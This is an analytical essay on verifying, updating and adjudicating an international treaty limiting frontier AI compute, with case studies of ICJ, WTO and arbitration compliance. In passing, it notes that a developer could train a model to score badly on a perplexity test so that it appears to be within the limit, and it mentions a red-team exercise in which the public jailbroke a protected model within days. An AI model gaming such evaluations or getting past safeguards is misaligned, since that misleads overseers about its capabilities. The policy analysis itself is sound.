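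Inspecting a company's code and laboratory notes would reveal most of what it knows, so Scher suggests automated reviewers that report only suspected breaches. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of AI research within several years. A secret project would then still need chips, but it would involve few people who could serve as witnesses. Scher is unsure how easy research restrictions would be to verify overall.

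### From suspicion to a verdict

Evidence that justifies an inspection may be far too weak to support a ruling. Suppose B has a list of 1,000 suspicious sites, 5% of which are in breach. B applies a test that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of innocent sites.

| | In breach | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

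Only 45 of the 140 flagged sites, or about 32%, are guilty, because innocent sites are so much more common. The test is far better at clearing sites, since more than 99% of those it doesn't flag are innocent.

A 32% chance of guilt may well justify an inspection, but it would not justify a verdict. Even inspections are limited to 20 a year under the MIRI draft, so visiting all 140 sites in one country would take seven years. For a tribunal to be 95% certain, the odds that the site is guilty must be 19 to 1. Before the test, they were 1 to 19. The evidence therefore has to be 19 × 19 = 361 times more likely if the site is guilty than if it is innocent, and a flag from this test is only nine times more likely.

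Three flags from independent tests of the same quality would be enough, since 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. But tests are independent only if they go wrong for different reasons. If heat from a factory can trigger two sensors meant to detect data centres, using both is not much better than using one.

The result also depends on the 5%, which nobody can measure. After three independent flags, a government that initially thought half the sites were in breach would be 99.9% sure of a violation, while one that initially thought 1 in 1,000 were would put the chance at 42%. Two honest governments could therefore disagree about the same readings, and a tribunal would have to choose a starting estimate for them. Physical evidence largely avoids this problem. If inspectors find 5,000 running AI chips in a building that A had declared as a warehouse, the starting estimates hardly matter.

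### Secrecy and transparency

In this example, about two-thirds of inspections would expose a site that had done nothing wrong. Harack and colleagues explain that the harm depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the inspectors learn beyond what they need, and how much the other side already knew. They recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that a later inspection reveals less.

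Secrets can also make an innocent government look guilty. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective inspections could have exposed biotechnology companies' trade secrets. A tribunal should therefore be careful about treating a refused inspection as an admission, unless the treaty provides that it counts as one.

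B's reluctance to expose its spy is an example of what political scientists call the disclosure dilemma. But B doesn't always have to reveal the secret to the tribunal. If a spy tells B which building to look at, B can ask for an inspection there, and the tribunal only needs the inspectors' report. The inspection makes verifiable a violation that was only observable. This works only if B can get an inspection without explaining its suspicions, and if the evidence is still there when the inspectors arrive. Evidence is more likely to remain if the violation involves chips, which are hard to move in a day, than if it involves a conversation about a new algorithm, which leaves much less behind.

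### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, argued on Fox News in September 2026 that nobody could check whether China was honouring commitments on AI, whereas Soviet commitments in the Cold War could be checked: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." The remark appears in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

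Sacks is right that AI is harder to monitor from a distance than nuclear weapons. According to Harack and colleagues, states verified every agreement on nuclear weapons before 1987 with their own satellites and other intelligence. A satellite can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Checking that China is keeping to a compute limit therefore requires its cooperation, and the methods for checking without exposing secrets are not ready. It is fair to say that most rules about what happens inside data centres can't be verified at present.

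It is wrong as a general claim. Inspectors could count declared chips now, and anyone can test a model that its developer has released. Harack and colleagues think even rules on computing could be made verifiable with a few years of work. Mauricio Baker, a researcher on AI verification, has argued that with certain preparations the difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites his view in its comparison with nuclear inspections. The strongest point in Sacks's favour is hidden computing capacity, since better devices in declared data centres would not help find undeclared ones. A few thousand missing chips could defeat a ban on research or a limit of 10^24 operations, but would matter less to a limit set a hundred or a thousand times higher.

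Sacks may also be asking for more certainty than governments usually get. US Secretary of State George Shultz, defending a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988, testified, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." Sacks has accepted less certainty in other cases. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, in May 2026 he cited the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi on AI and nuclear weapons as a success, although neither country can inspect the software in the other's nuclear forces.

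The government Sacks advises will partly determine whether he is still right in five years. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly. That would be a much smaller commitment than a treaty, and neither government would have to accept a limit or a judge first. If the two countries don't start building verification equipment until they want an agreement, they will have to negotiate it without a reliable way to check most of its terms.

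## Whether fixed rules survive fast technical change

A compute limit may stop being useful even if inspectors can check it perfectly. Governments care about what a model can do, and limiting compute controls that only indirectly. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. As algorithms and training data improve, developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time.

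### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

Researchers express these gains as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Their estimates vary widely. Scher and colleagues assume 3×, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found 2× to 6×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how little compute developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached.

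For a limit of 10^24 operations, the calculation is:

*equivalent compute at today's efficiency = 10^24 × (yearly gain)^(years)*

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
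| 50× (top of Epoch AI's range) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^29 |

By Epoch AI's best guess, a developer who obeyed the limit could in two years match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year instead, this would take a little over four years. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations only recently.

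The parties could keep lowering the limit to make up for this. At 10× a year, they would have to cut it to 10^22 operations after two years. But 16 H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites, could do that many in about a week, assuming fairly optimistic speeds. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that if progress continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments probably couldn't control AI through computing power at all.

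But past gains may overstate those developers would make under a limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured improvement may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers who couldn't scale up would miss some of these gains. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the results for frontier models are extrapolated from far smaller training runs.

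Epoch AI also thinks that better data explains a large part of the gains, and a limit on training wouldn't stop developers from improving their data. They could, for instance, use a large existing model to teach a small one (distillation). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Efficiency would therefore probably keep improving under a limit, though more slowly, unless the agreement also restricted research and the use of existing models as teachers.

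There are also reasons to expect faster change. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now helps with AI research. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the rate they assume.

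Some gains in AI capability bypass limits on training compute. Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, do better on hard problems by computing for longer when someone uses them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the best score on its capabilities index rising by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. A treaty limit set in August 2024 could have failed to cover this change, even if every training operation had been counted correctly.

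With estimates this far apart, the parties can't write an accurate schedule of future limits, but even a rough one could help. Suppose the limit falls automatically by a factor of 3 each year and the true gain is 10× a year. After two years the limit is about 11 times too loose, whereas an unchanged limit would be 100 times too loose. If the true gain is only 2× a year, the limit is by then about twice as strict as the parties intended, which they can correct by agreement.

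### A number or a principle

In 1992, the legal economist Louis Kaplow described the choice between rules and standards as mainly one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but people can follow it and judges can apply it more easily. The extra work is worthwhile when the same question comes up often.

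Writing a rule is less worthwhile if the rule soon needs replacing. Suppose a numerical limit takes 50 units of effort to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a principle takes 5 to write and 6 to apply. The two take the same total effort after nine applications. A limit that lasts ten years will easily be applied more often than that, but one that governments have to rewrite every year needs about ten applications a year to save effort. A compute limit might well get that many, since a company applies it whenever it checks whether a planned training run is legal. Most of the effort would go into getting the United States and China to agree on a new number every year.

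Suppose A and B want to prevent models that could help someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. They could ban training runs above 10^24 operations, or they could ban training any model that creates "an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm". Two cases show the difference:

- A company in A uses distillation to train an exceptionally good hacking model with 5 × 10^23 operations. The number allows this. A tribunal applying the principle could rule against A, but only after the model exists, and A could fairly object that nobody had told it where the line was.
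- A group of hospitals wants to spend 2 × 10^24 operations on a model that only reads medical scans. The number forbids it, though the model is harmless. The principle allows it, but the hospitals might hesitate to spend the money without a ruling.

A treaty can make a numerical limit more flexible by adding exceptions. The MIRI draft, for example, lets its technical body authorise larger training runs for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, subject to a veto by the United States or China. A principle based on unreasonable risk is harder to make predictable. A tribunal could publish guidance or build up precedents, but a precedent about one generation of models may be of little use for the next. How much risk is unreasonable is also a political question, and governments would give judges a lot of power by letting them answer it.

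Another possibility is to measure the model instead of the compute. In November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 have shown transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on how well they must be able to monitor AI behaviour before they cross it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

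Better algorithms wouldn't weaken a limit like this, because a model that learned more from the same compute would get a lower score and reach the limit sooner. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that perplexity may miss abilities a model gains in later training. OpenAI's test also uses the company's own code, so a treaty would need a text that both governments trusted. A developer that obtained the text could train its model to predict it badly and appear to be within the limit.

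### An arbitrator for systems that do not exist yet

Trade negotiators have a similar problem with products that haven't been invented yet. Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *International agreements on product standards*, model two countries that agree on safety standards for existing products but can't cover future ones. When a new product appears, one country imports it and the other exports it, and beforehand each is equally likely to have either role. The importer sets the standard and prefers one that is too strict on foreign goods. The exporter can complain but has nothing to offer in return on this product, so the importer gets its way.

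As a made-up example, suppose the importer gets 10 and the exporter 2 if the importer decides alone, while a better standard would give each of them 8. Before they know their roles, each country expects 6 without an agreement on new products and 8 with one. Both would have signed one if they could have written it. Once the product exists, the importer has no reason to accept 8 instead of 10.

Battigalli and Maggi add an arbitrator, whom either country can ask for a binding decision and who tries to maximise the two countries' combined welfare. The arbitrator knows less than the governments do, so suppose the governments expect its ruling to give them only 7 each. The exporter can now refuse any offer worth less than 7, so the importer offers a standard that gives the exporter 7 and the importer, say, 8.5. Neither country files a case, but each country's expected gain, before it knows whether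 it will be the importer or the exporter, rises from 6 to 7.75.

The arbitrator must be reasonably well informed, because one that is likely to favour the exporter too heavily could reduce the two countries' combined gain. Arbitration also helps less when both sides have something to trade, since they can then reach a good outcome on their own. If the exporter could pay the importer for a better standard, the arbitrator would add nothing. The exporter could pay 4. That would leave the exporter with 4 and the importer with 12, and each country's expected gain would again be 8.

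In an AI agreement, the country that builds a new kind of system is like the importer, because it decides how to use the system while other countries bear some of the risk. The argument for arbitration then depends on neither side knowing who will build these systems. If A expects to build them 80% of the time, its expected value without an arbitrator is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, more than the 8 it would get with a perfect arbitrator. In this example, A prefers arbitration only if it expects to build them less than three-quarters of the time. A government confident of staying ahead would therefore refuse arbitration, but it might accept if it thought the lead could change hands.

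The United States and China can trade chips, minerals and tariffs for concessions on AI, so an arbitrator might be of little use to them. One could help smaller countries more, because they have less to trade. In Battigalli and Maggi's model, the arbitrator rules immediately. A real arbitrator would first have to learn about an unfamiliar technology, and a mistake about a dangerous AI system could do far more harm than a badly chosen standard for paint or beef.

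The model also has a fixed rule that doesn't go out of date: treat foreign and domestic goods alike. Battigalli and Maggi find that this rule raises expected welfare whatever products appear, and that no other simple blanket rule in the model does. The AI equivalent might require a government to put its own companies' models through any safety test it demands of foreign ones. That would still make sense if developers changed how they train models. But it wouldn't prevent two countries from being equally reckless, so it couldn't replace a limit.

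### Changing the terms

The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the compute limits at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the Council's approval, and either the United States or China can veto it. The emergency power is fast enough, since even if efficiency improves 10× a year, it improves by only about 20% in a month. But if one of the two countries has better engineers and prefers the old, looser limit, it can let the change lapse after 30 days by withholding its approval.

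The drafters could reverse the default, so that a tighter limit stayed in force until the Council agreed to relax it. Then A couldn't restore the old limit alone. But one official could bind two superpowers for as long as either of them wanted to keep the tighter limit, and neither government is likely to accept that.

The draft relies partly on other restrictions to keep the limit meaningful. It bans research that would make frontier AI more capable, and training runs above 10^22 operations may use only techniques that the technical body has approved. The approval requirement guards against unexpected new methods better than a numerical limit does, but an undeclared run could still use them.

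The rest of the agreement can change only if every Council member agrees. Scher and colleagues intend this rule to protect the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken its limits, but the rule makes strengthening them just as hard. Countries have never formally amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty adapt it through review conferences every five years. The MIRI draft would hold a conference every three years, but a yearly gain of 10× would compound to 1,000× in that time.

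Governments have accepted faster ways of updating rules in other treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all parties. But those chemicals mattered much less to national security than AI does.

An expiry date makes the parties reconsider the terms. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a ten-year term that could be extended once by up to five years. The two countries used the extension, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has expired. Finke warns that if AI companies expect a limit to lapse, they will spend the remaining time preparing to build. A known end date could therefore set off a race.

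A limit can also become too strict if researchers learn to build powerful AI safely. Finke grades several conditions for relaxing it by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can check them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. None does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to check but has little to do with safety. A long period without AI incidents is also easy to check, but a country that wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents. Progress in safety and preparedness tracks the danger best, but the parties would struggle to agree on what counts as progress.

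One such condition might be that people cannot trick a model into giving harmful answers. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limit after the private test would have done so too soon.

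The table compares what happens if the parties can't agree on a change.

| Way of changing a limit | When it can happen | If the parties can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change under the MIRI draft | Immediately | The old limit returns after 30 days |
| Amendment by consensus | Whenever every Council member agrees | The old limit stays |
| Review conference | Every three years under the MIRI draft | The old limit stays |
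| Finke's expiry date | After five years | The limit ends |
| Automatic schedule | On dates fixed in advance | The scheduled change takes effect |

A state that can't get the terms changed might try to leave. Finke based the four-month notice period on the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must also hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It would still face the threat of Protective Actions, including strikes. A state could credibly threaten to leave over an outdated limit under Finke's terms, but the MIRI draft's exit conditions are so harsh that a dissatisfied state would probably stay and keep arguing.

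### Why changed circumstances rarely release a state

If a treaty has no exit clause, states generally can't withdraw unless every party consents or the treaty implies a right to do so. They can also claim a fundamental change of circumstances (*rebus sic stantibus*), but Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes this difficult. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

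An outdated compute limit would probably fail at least two of these tests. Negotiators of an AI agreement know that algorithms improve, so they have foreseen the change, if not its speed. The obligation also stays the same, because A still has to keep its runs below 10^24 operations, which is no harder than before. B is complaining that A's compliance has become less valuable to B, and Article 62 doesn't cover that.

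In 1997 the ICJ rejected a similar argument about new knowledge. Hungary cited political change, the project's falling economic value and advances in environmental science as grounds for ending a 1977 treaty that committed it and Czechoslovakia to building dams on the Danube. The court held that the scientific developments weren't completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had clauses that let the parties adapt to them. A judge would view an AI treaty with a procedure for revising its limits in much the same way, even if one party had blocked every revision.

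Finke thinks the claim most likely to succeed would be that a country outside the agreement had gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. That could transform the bargain. But if the drafters had included a withdrawal clause for that event, they could hardly say they hadn't foreseen it.

The doctrine is narrow for a good reason. If states could leave whenever a treaty stopped suiting them, nobody could rely on one.

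### How long a ruling takes

Hungary and Slovakia submitted the Danube case in July 1993 and waited more than four years for the judgment. If a state had filed an equally long case when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the judgment would come in February 2027. Epoch AI reports that the compute used for frontier training runs grows 5× per year, which amounts to a 625-fold increase in four years.

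Trade panels are meant to be faster. The WTO aims to finish a case in about a year, or 15 months with an appeal. Even in 15 months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 4 at the 3× rate and about 18 at the 10× rate. Some cases take far longer. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in October 2004 and got permission to retaliate in October 2019.

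AI companies replace their models much more quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 that November and GPT-5.2 in December. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index by mid-September 2026. By the time a 15-month case about GPT-5 ended, none of the three earlier models would have been OpenAI's latest. The ruling could still settle what a term means for future models, but it would come too late to affect GPT-5.

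An interim order could close some of this gap. The ICJ took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine in 2022. In 1999 it took one day to order the United States to delay the execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, but Arizona executed him anyway. The state asking for an order has to show that the court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that waiting could cause irreparable harm, but it doesn't have to prove its whole case.

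Suppose B objects on the first day of a 90-day training run. A court order 18 days later would come with 80% of the run left. If B discovers the run on day 80, even a fast court is probably too late. And if B can't say where the run is happening, nobody can check that A has stopped.

Interim orders could also be unfair to A. If A stops for a year and then wins, its model may be worthless, because by then competitors can build something similar with a fraction of the compute. B could therefore bring a weak case to slow A down. National courts often require a party seeking such an order to promise to cover the other side's losses if the case fails, and an AI treaty could do the same. It could also make each order expire after 30 days unless the judges renewed it.

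This would help most with disputes about what A is doing or what a term means, but it wouldn't help with an outdated limit. If A's run uses 5 × 10^23 operations and the limit is 10^24, A is complying, however dangerous the model may be, and B has no right under the treaty for the court to protect.

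## Whether powerful states accept and obey outside rulings

Even a prompt ruling on a clear rule is of little use if the losing state ignores it or never accepted the judge's authority. The United States and China have each publicly rejected a major judgment against them, but both have also changed policies after losing trade cases. Whether they would obey rulings under an AI agreement therefore depends partly on the kind of disputes it produces.

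### How often states agree to outside judges

The best general evidence comes from a random sample of pre-1987 treaties registered with the United Nations. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) describes the sample of about 145 agreements, with 71 on economics and 24 or 25 each on the environment, human rights and security. At least two trained coders independently read each agreement and answered more than 500 questions about its provisions. Other people judged what problems the parties had been trying to solve, so that a coder who saw a court in the text would not assume the parties had needed one.

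Only about half of the international agreements studied in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (Koremenos, 2007) have any provision on disputes. Some of those provisions only encourage friendly talks, so fewer agreements have a compulsory outside judge. Guzman argues that such judges are rare because a ruling can leave the two sides worse off overall. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that fewer than a third of environmental agreements mention disputes, compared with about twice that share of human rights agreements.

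States are more likely to include a dispute provision when they face uncertainty, when each could gain by cheating while the other cooperates, or when a government may later be tempted to break a promise it sincerely makes now. Economists call the last problem time inconsistency. Mauritius faced it when negotiating a 1973 investment treaty with France, because it wanted to reassure foreign investors that a future government would not seize their assets.

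A limit on frontier AI would probably involve all three problems, so on this evidence it should have some kind of dispute provision. But few treaties in the sample resemble such a limit. Of the 25 security agreements, only two involved serious uncertainty about what the other side was doing, and none involved time inconsistency.

In *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, Koremenos (2008) finds that states delegate dispute resolution to other bodies more often than any other task, frequently to an existing court or arbitral tribunal. Having a superpower among the signatories made no difference to whether states delegated. This counts against the idea that superpowers always refuse outside bodies, though superpowers may have delegated only where they had little to lose.

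The more precise an agreement is, the less likely it is to give an international body authority over disputes. Koremenos tried to extend this result to how completely an agreement covers future events, measured by its length, precision, annexes, references to other treaties and the complexity of the problem. Adding these measures together gave a correlation with outside adjudication of almost zero (−0.03), while weighting them statistically gave −0.45. The finding on precision alone is firmer. It is a problem for people who want an AI agreement to have both precise rules and an outside judge, because states seem more often to use one as a substitute for the other.

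Treaties that settle sea boundaries show how states behave when a court is already available. Ásgeirsdóttir and Steinwand (2015), in *Dispute settlement mechanisms and maritime boundary settlements*, studied 186 of them, signed between 1960 and 2008. Only 76 (41%) mention how to settle future disputes, and 56 of those specify negotiation, which effectively rules out a judge. The other 110 have no such provision, so members of the Law of the Sea Convention can still fall back on its four binding procedures. States therefore turned away from courts in about 30% of the treaties and left the default in place in most of the rest.

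Poorer states were more likely than rich ones to specify negotiation, which is cheaper and more flexible than using an outside judge. In a case over a ship that Spain had seized, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines put its legal costs at €500,000, a large sum for a country whose economy produced about $700 million a year. Many small states apparently prefer to avoid this expense, even though they may have the most to gain from an impartial judge.

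### Nicaragua v. United States

In April 1984 Nicaragua complained to the ICJ that the United States had mined its harbours, attacked its ports and oil facilities, and supported the Contra rebels who were fighting its government. Both countries had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) recounts that three days before Nicaragua filed, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the American acceptance no longer covered disputes about Central America. The court held that the announcement came too late, because in 1946 the United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance.

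The United States then stopped taking part in the case, and later in 1985 it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the House of Representatives voted to give the Contras another $100 million. Two days later the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and must stop and pay compensation. The United States ignored the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

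Congress ended military aid to the Contras in 1988, but the Iran–Contra scandal and peace talks in the region explain that better than the ruling does. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped the claim for compensation. The ruling may have helped American opponents of the war make their case, but it's hard to find any policy it changed.

The case probably also made governments warier of accepting a court's jurisdiction in advance. The United States had excluded many disputes under multilateral treaties, such as the UN Charter, from its acceptance. The court ruled anyway by applying customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as a matter of obligation. A government that excluded its military AI from a court's jurisdiction might worry that judges would use other law to rule on it.

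### The South China Sea arbitration

The Philippines began an arbitration against China in January 2013, under the Law of the Sea Convention. It challenged China's claim to historic rights inside the "nine-dash line", which covers most of the South China Sea, and complained that China was interfering with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. China refused to take part. It said the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention doesn't cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from compulsory procedures in 2006. The case went ahead without China, which lost its chance to choose one of the five arbitrators.

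In July 2016 the tribunal unanimously ruled that China had no legal basis to claim historic rights to resources inside the line. It also ruled that China had violated the Philippines' rights, for instance by building an artificial island in waters where the Philippines controls the resources. China called the award null and void. It has kept its island bases, and its coast guard has used water cannon against Philippine ships.

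China did change its behaviour at Scarborough Shoal, where the tribunal had found that it was unlawfully keeping Filipino fishermen away. A few months after the ruling, the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, set the award aside and visited Beijing, and China let the fishermen return to the surrounding waters. It did so as part of a political bargain, without accepting the award, and the access didn't last. Several other governments have cited the award in diplomatic notes, and in 2020 the United States aligned its position on Chinese claims with it. Other states therefore learned from the ruling who was in the right, as supporters of tribunals would expect, but their disapproval didn't hurt China enough to make it leave.

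Russia has shown how a powerful state can comply with a ruling without admitting it. In 2013 it seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship sailing under the Dutch flag, and refused to take part when the Netherlands brought a case. An international tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and crew. Russia freed the crew the next month under a domestic amnesty and released the ship the following year. In 2019 it paid the Netherlands €2.7 million, about half of what arbitrators had awarded.

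The South China Sea case also tested the exception for military activities. The tribunal declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese ships and Philippine marines because it was a military activity. But it did rule on China's island building, since China had said the islands were for civilian use. Under a similar exception in an AI agreement, a government that had called a data centre civilian could find it hard to call it military once another state complained.

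### The World Trade Organization

Powerful states have obeyed outside judges most often in trade. When the WTO's appeal judges ruled against American steel tariffs in November 2003, the European Union was ready to retaliate against American exports, and President George W. Bush ended the tariffs within a month. China removed its export quotas on rare earths after losing a case in 2014. Posner and Yoo report that in 41 clear wins for the complaining state between 1995 and 2000, the loser complied fully 73% of the time and at least partly 88% of the time.

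Compliance can still come too late to matter. The United States kept its steel tariffs in force for 21 months before complying, and it paid nothing for that period because WTO remedies normally apply only to the future. A state that broke a training limit for 21 months and then obeyed a ruling would still have the model it had trained.

The WTO's system was also vulnerable because any member could block appointments to its Appellate Body, the permanent seven-seat bench that heard appeals. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the body no longer had enough judges to hear a case. Do Hyun-jung (2026), in South Korea's Herald Business, summarises the American complaints that the judges invented obligations governments had never agreed to, stayed on cases after their terms had ended, missed the 90-day deadline for decisions, and treated their own past rulings almost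 as binding precedent. Do thinks the main reason was that many rulings limited how far the United States could protect its industries.

A government that loses a World Trade Organization (WTO) case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. In September 2020, a WTO panel ruled that US tariffs of 7.5% to 25% on roughly $370 billion of Chinese imports broke the rules. The United States appealed, and both the Trump and Biden administrations kept the tariffs. By September 2026, governments had made 25 of these appeals "into the void" (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). That month, the United States blocked the selection of new judges for the 100th time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026).

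Even so, governments still use the system. In the two years to March 2026 they brought 22 new cases. They also accepted five panel rulings without appeal and settled eight disputes themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Sixty-one members, including China and the European Union but not the United States, have joined a temporary arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals. In July 2025 those arbitrators ruled against China in a dispute with the European Union over patents.

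At a meeting in November 2026, Brazil asked for a panel to examine new American duties on its goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can again block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. Brazil may still want a ruling to strengthen its position in negotiations and justify its own response.

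The United States was thus able to disable the court on its own, without leaving the treaty or openly refusing to obey the court. It did this even though it had brought more cases under the system than any other government, 124 in all. An AI agreement that required consensus to appoint judges would have the same weakness.

### Where the leading AI states stand

Most states that are important in developing AI or making its chips have either refused the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction or limited it in military matters.

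| State | General acceptance of the ICJ | Limits on security disputes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No, withdrew in 1985 | Says it alone can judge its security needs under trade rules |
| China | No | Excludes military activities under the Law of the Sea Convention |
| Britain | Yes | Excludes nuclear disarmament cases unless all five recognised nuclear powers take part |
| France | No, withdrew in 1974 | Excludes military activities under the Law of the Sea Convention |
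| Germany | Yes, since 2008 | Excludes its military deployments abroad and military use of its territory |
| India | Yes | Excludes armed conflict, self-defence and related matters |
| Japan | Yes | No general military exclusion |
| Netherlands | Yes | No general military exclusion |
| South Korea | No | Excludes military activities under the Law of the Sea Convention |

The United States and China are also wary of clauses that send disputes under a particular treaty to the court. Both opted out of the one in the Genocide Convention. The United States did accept one covering consular rights. Under that clause, the court ruled in 2004 that American courts must review the cases of 51 Mexicans sentenced to death without proper access to their consulate. President Bush told state courts to comply, but also withdrew from the clause so that nobody could bring another such case. Oklahoma's governor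 spared one of the prisoners. Texas refused to comply, and the Supreme Court held that the president couldn't force it to. Texas executed another of the prisoners in 2008.

A government may want to comply with a ruling but be unable to. If an AI tribunal ordered a company to stop training a model, the company might challenge the order in its own country's courts. Before joining the agreement, a state would need to pass a law making the tribunal's rulings binding on its developers.

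Security exceptions would probably matter more for AI agreements than whether states generally accept the ICJ's jurisdiction. WTO rules let a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in certain situations, such as wartime. The United States says that panels cannot review its use of this exception. Panels have disagreed, and in December 2022 they rejected its security defence of its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States refused to remove the tariffs and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case. That same month, China filed a WTO complaint about American export restrictions on advanced chips, including those used for AI. The United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for WTO dispute settlement.

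China has backed a new body for mediation. In May 2025, 33 states signed a convention in Hong Kong to create the International Organization for Mediation, which opened there that October. It can mediate disputes between states, between a state and a foreign investor, and between companies. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented it as a way to settle disputes without a winner and a loser.

The organisation is good evidence that China will accept outsiders who help with a negotiation, and even pay to host them, but much weaker evidence that China would let them decide the outcome. The United States has not joined and would probably doubt the neutrality of a mediator based in China, so the two governments might find it easier to agree to mediation than to agree on a mediator. China accepts some binding decisions on trade. It rejects them mainly on territory and security, and would probably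 treat frontier AI the same way.

### Whether states obey independent judges less

Posner and Yoo, who distrust judges with fixed terms, expect states to obey a tribunal more often when those states have more control over it. They tested this with data from Ginsburg and Richard McAdams on whether states obeyed the ICJ between 1947 and 2003.

| How the court got the case | States complied | Rate |
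|---|---|---|
| Both states agreed to submit that dispute | 12 of 14 | 86% |
| A clause in a treaty | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| General acceptance in advance | 4 of 10 | 40% |

This fits their argument, but there are very few cases. If two more states had obeyed in the last group, its rate would have equalled the rate for treaty clauses. The data also leave out 53 of the 92 disputes, because nobody had classified the outcome. Posner and Yoo also admit that states may agree to submit a dispute only when it is simple or not very important.

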